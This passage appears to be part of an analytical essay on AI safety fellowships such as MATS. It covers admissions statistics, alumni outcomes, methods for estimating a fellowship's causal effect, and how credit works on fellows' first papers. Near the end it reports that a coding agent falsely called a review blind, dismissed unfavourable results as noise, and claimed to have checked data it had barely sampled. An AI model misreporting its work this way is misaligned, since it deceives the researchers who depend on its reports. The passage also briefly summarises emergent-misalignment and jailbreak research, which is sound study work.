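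A more cautious reading is that a junior researcher should try to publish something without her senior coauthor before graduating or soon afterwards, while she can still ask for advice. She doesn't need to change subject right away, because keeping the same topics in the first three years was associated with more success later. Under Shen and Barabási's method, a follow-up paper on the same subject also increases her share of the credit for the joint work. She can keep writing with people she met through her mentor, since none of these studies links that to worse results.

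Students in large groups may benefit most from a second source of advice. Zeng and colleagues recommend several mentors, and Hong and colleagues suggest pairing a junior adviser with a senior one to give a student both close attention and a wide set of contacts. Neither study tested whether these arrangements work.

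## Mentor-matched AI safety fellowships: who is admitted and what alumni do next

AI safety fellowships already give junior researchers something like the pair of advisers that Hong and colleagues recommend. At MATS, each fellow has a mentor and a research manager, a MATS staff member who follows the fellow's progress and helps when the project stalls. MATS has also published a good deal of data about its applicants and alumni, which makes it possible to look for the four explanations in a programme designed to help junior researchers.

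### From application to extension

MATS now runs three cohorts a year. Applications closed on 6 September 2026 for the winter 2027 cohort, which will run for 12 weeks from January. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, applicants first choose one or more of seven broad tracks, such as empirical research, theory or biosecurity. Those who pass this stage apply to streams within their tracks. A stream is a research agenda led by one or more mentors, and MATS compares applying to streams with applying to doctoral supervisors.

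Many technical streams have used coding tests, most hold interviews, and MATS gives the example of one that asks for about 12 hours of research. Streams and applicants then rank each other, and MATS uses both sets of rankings to send each successful applicant a single offer. A stream may rank someone who gets no offer because its places go to people it ranked higher.

Fellows work 40 hours a week and receive $1,600 a week, housing, travel, office space and weekday meals. They can expect to meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, or 12 hours over the 480-hour programme, with more frequent contact by text message. Fellows usually submit a research plan halfway through and present their work at a symposium at the end.

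After the first 12 weeks, fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS awards extensions based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work so far (MATS, 2026). About 75% of fellows continue, and extensions account for roughly 60% of all the time fellows spend in the programme. Most alumni have therefore had a senior colleague in the field for at least nine months.

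Other fellowships draw on the same mentors and applicants. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reviewing the winter 2023–24 cohort for MATS, describe the Astra Fellowship, which Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, ran at the same time and with the same stipend. Some MATS mentors said they would otherwise have mentored for a different programme, and one fellow would have gone to Astra. MATS's advice to applicants lists more than a dozen alternatives, including LASR Labs, the Pivotal Research Fellowship and, for governance, the GovAI Fellowship. People whom MATS rejects may therefore find similar mentoring elsewhere, which makes it harder to measure what MATS adds.

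### Who gets in

In winter 2023–24, MATS accepted 63 of 429 applicants, or 15%. Individual mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. The programme has since become more selective. For summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied and about 120 received offers, or 5.5% (MATS, 2026).

These analyses are unsigned, and some of their written conclusions contradict their tables. For example, according to the commentary in MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share of applicants whose highest degree is a bachelor's has grown, but in the table it falls from 44% to 35%. The tables are more reliable than the commentary, and signed publications by MATS staff on the same subject, where they exist, are more reliable than the tables.

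For summer 2026, a language model first screened out applicants who clearly fell short, and then language models scored the rest against set criteria. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* gives the formula for the empirical track, the largest:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

The research mark counts in full if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the streams they applied to, at 85% if it is in an adjacent area and at 60% if it is distant. If two applicants both get 3 out of 4 on everything, but one has worked on AI safety and the other on an unrelated subject, the first scores 3.0 and the second 2.4. The average among applicants who reached the final stage was about 2.5. The formula favours people who have already started doing this kind of work.

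In the final stage, each stream reviewed its own applicants. The table, from MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, divides the 1,683 empirical applicants into fifths by score.

| Fifth of applicants by score | Reached the final stage | Ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 16% | 0.9% |
| Second | 30% | 2.7% |
| Third | 31% | 3.0% |
| Fourth | 58% | 8.4% |
| Highest | almost 100% | 28.7% |

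Some low-scoring applicants reached the final stage by other routes, such as an outstanding coding test, but few of them impressed a stream's mentors. Even in the top fifth, most applicants went unranked.

MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* also found a link between applicants' references and their chances of being ranked. It sorted referees into eight types, and having a referee at an AI safety organisation made the largest difference. Of the 250 applicants with such a referee, 19.6% were ranked by at least one stream, compared with 7.2% of everyone else. However, "everyone else" includes 412 people with no recorded references, most of whom probably dropped out or failed early, and only three of them were ranked. Excluding them raises the comparison figure to 8.9%.

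The remaining gap could arise because stream mentors trust people they know, or because a junior who has worked at an AI safety organisation is better prepared. In the second case, selection would favour people who have already had a senior colleague in the field.

### Predicting who does well

If strong applicants do well regardless of what a fellowship teaches them, application data should predict their later success. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* tested this for four cohorts, using data such as education, coding scores and, for the later two cohorts, reviewers' scores. It counted fellows as successful if they had published at least one paper after the program.

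The analysis reports the model's AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model scored a random fellow who published above a random fellow who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. In the earliest cohort, 26 fellows had published and 16 had not, which makes 416 such pairs. The AUC was 0.72, so the model ordered about 300 of them correctly.

Across the four cohorts, the AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.78, which is moderately good. But MATS calculated these figures in-sample, on the same fellows it used to fit each model. A model with several predictors and only 21 to 87 fellows will partly fit chance patterns in the data, and would do worse on new people. The margins of error are also wide, running from 0.56 to 0.97 for the cohort with the highest AUC.

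The models also seem to leave out fellows who went on to the extension, including many of the most successful. In each of the three earlier cohorts, the number of people in the model equals the number who did not continue, or is one lower. In MATS's publication records for those cohorts and the one before, 69 of 116 fellows who stopped after the main programme had published (59%), compared with 134 of 179 who continued (75%). Fellows in the extension had more time with their mentors, but those mentors had also endorsed them, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the extra time.

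Where reviewers had scored applicants' publication records, that score best predicted later publication. Selection would produce this pattern, since people who could already publish would keep publishing.

Application data predicted mentors' ratings of their fellows less well. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that it accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in three successive cohorts, though the commentary gives 25% as the upper limit. Mentors, who had chosen these fellows themselves, rated them on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the programme's mission, but a mentor who liked a fellow tended to give high marks on all four.

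### Why the correlations are weak among admitted fellows

All these results describe people MATS had already admitted, and this alone can make a useful predictor look useless. If a programme admits only applicants with high scores, its fellows' scores hardly differ, so they can't explain much of the difference in the fellows' performance. Statisticians call this range restriction.

Suppose a score has a correlation of r with research performance among all applicants, and the programme admits people purely by that score. If u is the spread (standard deviation) of scores among fellows divided by the spread among all applicants, the correlation among fellows is

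r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

If scores are normally distributed and a program admits the top 5.5% of applicants by score alone, the standard deviation of scores among fellows is about 0.38 times that among applicants (u ≈ 0.38). A correlation of 0.5 between score and performance among applicants would then shrink to 0.21 among fellows, and the score would seem to explain under 5% of the variation in performance instead of 25%. Real admissions depend on more than one score, so the loss is usually smaller.

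MATS used a coding test for several years. Its *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that applicants' scores predicted admission with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.78, but that the scores' correlations with mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 in three cohorts. It recommends dropping or de-emphasising the test. But Rocket and colleagues reported that in winter 2023–24, 40% of accepted fellows had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants. The test can't distinguish between fellows with perfect scores, though it may still have kept out people who could not program.

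A second effect can even turn a correlation negative. Weak programmers usually get in only if they are impressive in another way, such as in their knowledge of AI safety, while strong programmers can get in without that. Among fellows, better programmers will then tend to be weaker in the other quality, even if the two are unrelated among applicants. Consistent with this, in two of the three cohorts, fellows with higher coding scores got lower marks for knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission.

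The same caution applies to references. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers one cohort, the one before summer 2026. The 32 fellows with a referee at an AI safety organisation had an average mentor rating of 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the other 54. In a smaller group of 59 fellows with complete data, reviewers' scores explained 18.3% of the variation in ratings, and adding the type of reference did not raise that figure. Most likely, the reviewers had already taken account of what such a reference indicates, since they scored fellows partly on motivation to work on AI safety.

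These ratings offer a rough test for favouritism. If streams had admitted otherwise weak applicants because of their well-placed referees, fellows with such referees should have been rated lower than the rest, but they were rated slightly higher. This is only mild evidence that the streams were right to trust these references, because a mentor who trusts the referee may also rate the fellow more kindly.

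### What alumni do next

MATS's best-known figure is that 80% of its alumni work in the field. The announcement of the autumn 2026 cohort gives the most precise version, that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and adds that 10% of the same group have co-founded AI safety startups that are still active. Other announcements, such as the call for applications for summer 2026, give about 80% for alumni in general.

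The date limit excludes everyone who finished in 2025 or later, including people still in an extension, and means those counted have had time to find a job. The announcement does not define working "directly" in the field, so it is unclear whether that includes, for example, an independent researcher on a short grant.

The larger gap is that MATS has no matching figure for the applicants it rejected. Most people who spend hours applying to an AI safety programme want to work in AI safety. If 60% of comparable rejected applicants now do so, at most 20 percentage points of the 80% rate among alumni could be due to the fellowship. If 75% do, at most 5 points could be.

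Of the winter 2023–24 fellows, 24% told MATS that if they had not joined the program, they would probably have done independent alignment research (research on making AI systems act as their developers intend) without a mentor, and 13% that they would have done it with one. So up to 37% expected to be doing this work anyway. Another 21% would have worked at a technology company outside the field, and 13% would have taken classes. These were plans for a single winter, and many people who would have spent it elsewhere might have moved into AI safety later.

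In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One respondent was working on making AI systems more capable.

The 78% is close to the 80% that MATS advertises, but more than half of the alumni did not reply. A 46% response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom 56 were known to be working on alignment. The true share could be from 36%, if none of the nonrespondents were working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were. People who have left a field are probably less likely to answer its surveys, so the true share may be below 78%.

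A manual review of profiles of 647 participants and alumni from nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI and Pivotal, found that 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship. About 12% had done one before and 11% afterwards. MATS alumni were more likely to have done another fellowship before it (15%) than after it (7%), which suggests that some people use the other programmes as a stepping stone to MATS. The review also roughly estimated that 4.5% worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. That estimate relies on quick judgements about what each person's job involved and, like the survey, has no comparison group.

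The overlap between programmes makes it harder to credit any of them with what alumni do next. If someone completes two fellowships and then gets a job in AI safety, both programmes can list her as a success.

### What alumni credit

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and analysed 106 of the 123 responses. The unsigned May 2026 analysis gives the number of respondents who named each way the programme had helped them.

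| What MATS provided | Respondents who named it |
|---|---|
| More research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from the mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

According to the commentary, alumni named skill less often than connections and credentials, but skill is at the top of the table with 32 mentions. The commentary would be right if résumé, connections and references were added together, for 75 mentions. However, some respondents must have named several things, since there were 126 mentions in total, and anyone who named all three of those categories would be counted three times in the 75.

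Anyone could answer the survey, and those who did were mostly engaged and successful alumni. The job figures are also hard to believe. In the most recent group, 94% of respondents supposedly worked at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a leading AI company, which is possible only if most employers counted as both.

Skill also ranked first in the signed 2024 survey, which is more reliable. Among respondents who had got past the first round of a job application, 49% said MATS had increased their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had given them what MATS calls legible career capital (achievements an employer can easily recognise). Only 8% said it had not contributed.

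Among respondents, apparently only those who had published, 78% said the publication possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS. Far fewer (8%) thought the programme had made the work much better.

### Applying the four explanations

Selection plainly accounts for much of the success of MATS alumni. The programme admits about one applicant in 20, favours relevant experience and checks references. Like the able juniors in the earlier example of 1,000, its alumni would probably have done better than other applicants even without the fellowship. MATS's own staff think talent is very unevenly distributed and designed the admissions process to find the few most promising applicants. The better that process works, the harder it is to judge the fellowship's value from its alumni's later success.

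But selection can't easily account for what alumni say about particular events. Of the 2024 respondents, 63% said they had met a collaborator at MATS, which is something people usually know. Their guesses about whether they would have found another collaborator without MATS are less reliable.

Skill was the most common answer in both surveys, which supports the training explanation. Fellows in winter 2023–24 rated their own improvement at between 1.3 and 1.9 points on ten-point scales for technical depth, breadth of knowledge, judgement about research directions and their account of how their work would reduce risk. Self-ratings are weak evidence, but MATS also found in 2024 that the least valuable mentors were generally those with very little time for their fellows or less experience of mentoring. This is stronger evidence. A mentor's reputation does not depend on her free time, so the finding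 suggests that what mentors do matters too. It also agrees with Xing and colleagues' view that the mentor's attention explains why students in large groups more often leave academia.

Fellows may get much of their training from each other. In the same survey, 82% of respondents called their peers the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. Part of a fellowship's advantage may therefore come from working alongside other able juniors, as may have happened in Waldinger's mathematics departments.

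Fellows can borrow credibility from the programme as well as from their mentor. An employer who sees MATS on a résumé learns that the candidate was among the 5% of applicants admitted. That information is useful even if the fellowship taught her nothing, because MATS has already done some of the employer's screening. Admission alone would then improve her prospects, and the résumé effect that 30 alumni reported would largely come from employers knowing they had been selected. Researchers could test this by sending employers the same anonymised résumé with and without the fellowship and asking whom they would interview.

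The most direct evidence is for continued access. Through MATS, 63% of the 2024 respondents met a collaborator and 54% met a mentor or adviser. Some were still working with their mentors, and one had been discussing research with his for almost two years. The extension formally continues the relationship, and mentors help decide who gets it.

*Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests why access might matter so much in this field. It argues that AI safety organisations have too few senior people to supervise juniors, so they hire people who need little supervision, and that the best evidence of this is that they, or a colleague they trust, have worked directly with the person. The post gives no data, but its argument would explain why a mentor's reference, which 21 alumni named, is valuable. MATS's own admissions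 figures also show that streams pick applicants with such references more often.

Some alumni also reported drawbacks. One 2024 respondent said that leaving for MATS had slightly harmed their relationship with their doctoral supervisor, and another thought staying in an engineering job would have built stronger engineering skills. One came away feeling out of place in the field and less involved in it. A survey that mostly reaches engaged alumni will miss many such people.

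### Comparing applicants just above and below the line

Economists often study selective programmes with a regression discontinuity design, which compares people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly missed out. The two groups should be almost equally able, so if their careers later diverge, the programme is the likely cause.

MATS has two admission lines. The first, a cutoff on the score that decides who reaches the final stage, is poorly suited to estimating the effect of a place. The score is convenient because it is a single number, but few applicants near the line end up with a place, as the table of fifths shows. Suppose that just passing the line raises the chance of a place from 2% to 6%, and that a place makes someone 20 percentage points more likely to work in AI safety. The share working in the field would then be 0.8 percentage points (4% of 20) higher just above the line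 than just below it, which is far too small to detect.

The second line is at the end of the streams' ranked lists. For summer 2026, streams ranked 189 applicants and MATS made about 120 offers, leaving nearly 70 people whom at least one stream wanted and who received no initial offer. MATS could look up what both groups are doing two years later, from public profiles rather than a survey, so that silence does not distort the result. It could then estimate

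Y = a + b × offer + c × distance

within each stream. Here Y is 1 if the person works in AI safety and 0 if not, offer is 1 if she received an initial offer, and distance is how many places above or below the line she was. The term with c accounts for higher-ranked applicants being somewhat stronger, and b is the jump at the line, which is the effect of the offer.

One cohort would be too small. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 80% in the share working in the field requires about 80 people in each group. For a rise from 70% to 80%, it requires about 290 in each, or four to five cohorts the size of summer 2026's. Adjusting for applicants' distance from the admission cutoff increases these numbers. With three cohorts a year, MATS could collect enough near misses in about two years, but would then have to wait for their careers to develop. It may already have usable records from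 earlier cohorts.

Many near misses will also get in eventually. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that streams ranked 15.2% of the 567 summer 2026 applicants who had applied before, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Others will come off the waiting list or join another fellowship. MATS should still compare people by their first result, because those who reapply are likely to be more determined than those who give up, and dropping them or moving them to the admitted group would reintroduce selection bias.

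Comparing applicants who got offers with near misses understates the effect of attending, because some near misses attend later and some people with offers don't attend. The standard correction is to divide the difference in outcomes by the difference in attendance. Suppose 95% of people with an offer attend, 25% of near misses attend later, and the share working in AI safety is 14 points higher among those with an offer. The offer raised attendance by 70 points, so the estimated effect of attending is 14/0.70, or 20 points. People who go to other fellowships are harder to adjust for. If half of the near misses find equally good mentoring elsewhere, the comparison measures only what MATS adds to the alternatives.

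A lottery would be cleaner. Streams would admit their strongest applicants as usual and draw lots among those near the line. They would lose little by this if MATS's unsigned analysis is right that ranking people finely within the top fifth of applicants is "largely guesswork". Mentors may object, since Rocket and colleagues wrote that mentors' time is the main constraint and that MATS would sooner reject a strong applicant than accept a weak one. Limiting the lottery to people a stream has already judged good enough would avoid forcing a weak fellow on anyone.

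Either method measures the effect on applicants near the admission cutoff, who may benefit more or less than the strongest applicants. If, as MATS believes, most of its impact comes from a few exceptional people, the result will be a poor guide to the average value of a place. It would be more useful to a funder deciding whether to pay for additional places, since those would go to people near the cutoff.

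Neither method can show whether a fellowship increases the number of people working in AI safety or only gives fellows jobs that near misses would otherwise have had. Suppose 100 fellows and 100 near misses compete for 140 jobs, and the fellowship's only effect is to make employers prefer fellows. If 80 fellows and 60 near misses are hired, the comparison shows a gain of 20 percentage points, although 140 people would have been hired without the programme too.

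A difference at the line would rule out selection, but it would not distinguish among the other three explanations. For that, MATS would need more than job titles. It could collect a research proposal from everyone in both groups a year later and have the proposals graded blind, as suggested earlier. If fellows got more jobs but wrote no better proposals, credentials or contacts would be the likelier cause. If fellows wrote better proposals, some of the benefit must have come from what they learned from their mentors or each other.

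## First papers with prominent AI safety researchers

A fellow's first paper is often the only part of a fellowship that outsiders can inspect. The mentor is usually a coauthor, so readers have to work out what the fellow did. Rocket and colleagues report that over 60% of MATS fellows still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment at the end of the winter 2023–24 programme.

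### Author order and contribution statements

Fellows' papers mostly list the junior researchers first and the mentor last. Owain Evans, a MATS mentor at the research group Truthful AI, lists many of his recent papers this way on his website. Several juniors often share first authorship, with asterisks marking their equal contribution, so a citation that gives only the first-listed name credits just one of them.

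In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested whether people can answer questions about a story they haven't read after two AI models argue for opposite answers. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without help. The first three of the paper's ten authors contributed equally.

The first author, Akbir Khan of University College London, led the project and was not a MATS fellow. MATS lists the second and third authors, John Hughes and Dan Valentine, as its fellows. According to the contribution statement, Hughes ran the experiments with language models and led infrastructure work, while Valentine ran the experiments with people. The fourth author led the writing. The last author, Ethan Perez of Anthropic, advised on the research and "generated a tremendous amount of experimental ideas."

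An employer can learn from this statement that Hughes could build and run a large set of experiments, but less about whether he could have chosen them, since many of the ideas came from Perez.

### Who chooses the question

MATS says in *Summer 2025* that fellows develop their research directions with their mentors and become more independent during the programme. How much choice they have depends on the mentor. Boyd Kane, a fellow from January to March 2026, wrote in *MATS 9 retrospective and advice* (2026) that his stream spent about five of the twelve weeks exploring and encouraged fellows to pursue their own ideas. In most other streams, as far as Kane could tell, fellows looked at one or two projects for up to two weeks and then started work.

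Mentors have a reason to prefer questions close to their own research. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, 95% of mentors said that time spent on an additional fellow would be taken from their own projects, and progress on those projects was among the benefits they named most often.

Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of AI models, and has supervised more than 30 MATS papers. He describes his main role as lending fellows his research taste while they develop their own. By taste he means tacit skills, such as choosing a problem or recognising a dead end, that take a long time to learn but little time to use. A good first paper may therefore partly reflect the mentor's judgement.

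### Four papers and what the fellows did next

The debate paper and the three others below were chosen because they succeeded. They show how fellows' papers come about, but they can't show that a fellowship or a mentor helped anyone's career.

Before MATS, Hughes was a machine-learning engineer at Speechmatics. According to MATS's profile, *John Hughes*, Perez has mentored him since summer 2023, and the debate paper won a best paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2024. Hughes then worked as a contractor with Anthropic, where he now does research. His ML Anthology record includes a 2025 paper on jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards), with Hughes as first author and Perez among the senior authors, and a 2026 paper without Perez. Valentine was second author on another 2025 jailbreak paper, with Perez as last author.

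The second paper came from Evans's group. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user. The model's answers on unrelated subjects then included malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. Daniel Tan, the MATS fellow, was second of eight authors and contributed equally with the first and third.

In their ICML slides, Betley and colleagues call the finding "a coincidental discovery" from an earlier project. Betley and Evans coauthored the earlier paper without Tan, so Tan probably joined to work on a question the group had already found. In January 2026 *Nature* published a follow-up, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, with Tan as fourth of nine authors.

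Two of Nanda's fellows, Ed Turner and Anna Soligo, worked with colleagues to reproduce the same phenomenon in models with half a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), whereas earlier work had needed 32 billion. Smaller models are much cheaper to study. The two fellows took turns as first author, Turner on that paper and Soligo on a companion paper about what happens inside the models, and Nanda was last author on both.

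Soligo was also first author of a third paper, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, with Turner second and Nanda last. She presented it at an Imperial College London seminar in November 2025.

The fourth paper came from Anthropic's own fellowship. In May 2025, Runjin Chen worked there under Jack Lindsey on *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*. The project stopped after the team learned that OpenAI had done similar work. In August, Anthropic announced *Persona vectors* (2025), a method for finding the patterns of neural activity behind traits such as flattery, and said that fellows had led the research. By April 2026, Chen was one of five core contributors to *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, an Anthropic paper on how a model represents emotions. Lindsey was its last author.

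In all four cases, a fellow published again with the same mentor. Continued access could explain this, but so could mentors choosing to keep working only with their strongest fellows.

Most fellows have a less striking start. MATS followed 36 fellows whose extension ran from April to July 2024, and about 75% published something, counting blog posts and code. MATS reports that 57% had a peer-reviewed paper, but it describes this as a share of the whole group in one place and of those who had published in another, which would be 43% of the group. About five months later, 18 fellows answered questions, and three of them had no job. MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a leading AI company and did so.

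### Where readers see the mentor's name

Major machine-learning conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, though reviewers may still recognise a paper from its preprint, as the ICLR studies showed. After review, everyone who might read, cite or report on the paper can see the names.

Anthropic's announcement of *Persona vectors* calls the research "our" work and credits the fellows in one sentence at the end. VentureBeat's headline names Anthropic, though the article opens by crediting the fellowship. This kind of attention helps a paper reach readers, but many of them will remember the company rather than the fellows.

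Crediting practices vary. Anthropic credits MATS and its own fellowship near the start of *Assistant axis*, another announcement. MATS gives its fellows the most prominence, putting the fellow's name above the author list on its page for each paper. Its page for the *Nature* paper begins with Tan, the fourth author.

First authorship also brings junior researchers some direct attention. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that people who want advice should write to first authors more often than to the "fancy academic" at the end of the author list, because first authors are more likely to have time. He added that people who joined his team within the last six months can often mentor newcomers well.

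### How much a paper counts in hiring

Several mentors work at the companies that fellows hope to join, so their view is close to an employer's. In winter 2023–24, mentors evaluated 56 fellows and judged that 77% could write a first-author paper for a top conference, but only 41% could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team. They therefore considered at least 36% of the fellows able to write such a paper but not ready for such a job.

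In a MATS survey of 16 fellows at the end of the 2024 extension, at least 60% worried about their technical readiness, including top companies' requirements for three to five years of engineering experience. A paper doesn't replace that experience, but it can still help. One respondent to the 2024 alumni survey told MATS that the skills and workshop paper from the programme "led directly" to a job in alignment.

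Nanda's admissions process suggests what a senior researcher looks for when he can judge people directly. He asks applicants to spend about 12 hours on a research problem of their choice and submit a write-up, and says he wants the most promising people rather than those with the best credentials. He values clear writing, good choice of problems, technical skill and scepticism about one's own results. These are criteria for a fellowship, but at least one former fellow now works for him at Google DeepMind.

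Kane thinks a good paper and a mentor's recommendation are far more likely to lead to a job than casual networking or an application through a company's website. By Kane's rough estimate, 10 to 15% of the early 2026 cohort received job offers during the main programme or shortly afterwards. A company can also judge a junior through contract work, as Anthropic could with Hughes before it employed him as a researcher.

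### A known mentor or a project of one's own

Kane's account supports the case for a well-known mentor. Kane joined the programme without a doctorate, formal research experience or a first-author paper at a highly rated conference, and had never worked with a high-profile researcher. Kane argues that such people gain most from their mentor's endorsement, while those already established gain less and may have little reason to join.

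Knowing people in the mentor's circle also saves time. Kane would have pursued two ideas that other researchers were already working on, but found out while chatting with fellows over dinner. Chen's team also had work that overlapped with OpenAI's. Someone working alone may not learn of an overlap until the other group publishes.

Computing costs also matter. MATS gave each fellow $1,000 a week for computing, and Kane and a teammate requested another $3,000, for a total of $27,000 over twelve weeks. Kane had thought a salary could cover such experiments, but now thinks this is largely impossible. Costs depend on the research question, though. Fellows in the same cohort who trained models by reinforcement learning (rewarding good outputs) sometimes spent over $40,000, while a junior researcher working on the small models that Turner and Soligo developed would need much less.

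Still, a mentor's time is limited. Kane's pair sometimes learned at their weekly meeting that a full day's work could never have worked out. Such feedback is useful, but it leaves most daily decisions to the fellows.

When junior researchers run their own projects, choosing the question, designing the experiments and writing the paper, readers do not have to guess which parts came from a senior author. By Shen and Barabási's reasoning, this matters most when the mentor is already known for the subject, as Evans is for emergent misalignment. But fewer people may read an unknown author's paper, and there may be nobody to stop the author from spending months on a poor question.

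A junior researcher can combine the two options by first doing a small project alone, which Nanda asks applicants for anyway, and using it to get a mentor. MATS expects more independence during the extension, so fellows can then lead a project further from their mentor's agenda. Xing and colleagues found that moving a moderate distance from a mentor's topics was associated with greater impact, though their evidence comes from other sciences. For a beginner with a thin record, a paper with an attentive mentor is probably the better first choice, while a researcher who already has good papers with senior colleagues has more to gain from one without them.

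### When AI agents run the experiments

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision, are changing what it means to have "run the experiments" for a paper. Nanda told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that people entering a field are making a mistake if they don't use language models, provided they understand the models' weaknesses.

Kane used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for all programming at MATS and describes some of those weaknesses. When Kane asked for a blind review of two datasets, the agent often named the behaviour under study in the file name, then reported that the review had been blind. It also dismissed unfavourable results as noise and claimed to have checked data that it had barely sampled. Kane settled on supervising two main experiments at a time because running four at once had produced critical logical flaws in all of them.

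This is one fellow's experience, and Kane expects the details to become outdated quickly. But if agents write most of the code, a contribution statement like the one for Hughes in 2024 is weaker evidence that a fellow can program. The fellow then contributes more by designing a fair test and noticing when the agent hasn't carried it out, which author lists don't record. An employer could ask a candidate which errors the agents made and how the candidate found them. A mentor who saw the weekly results could cover the same points in a reference.
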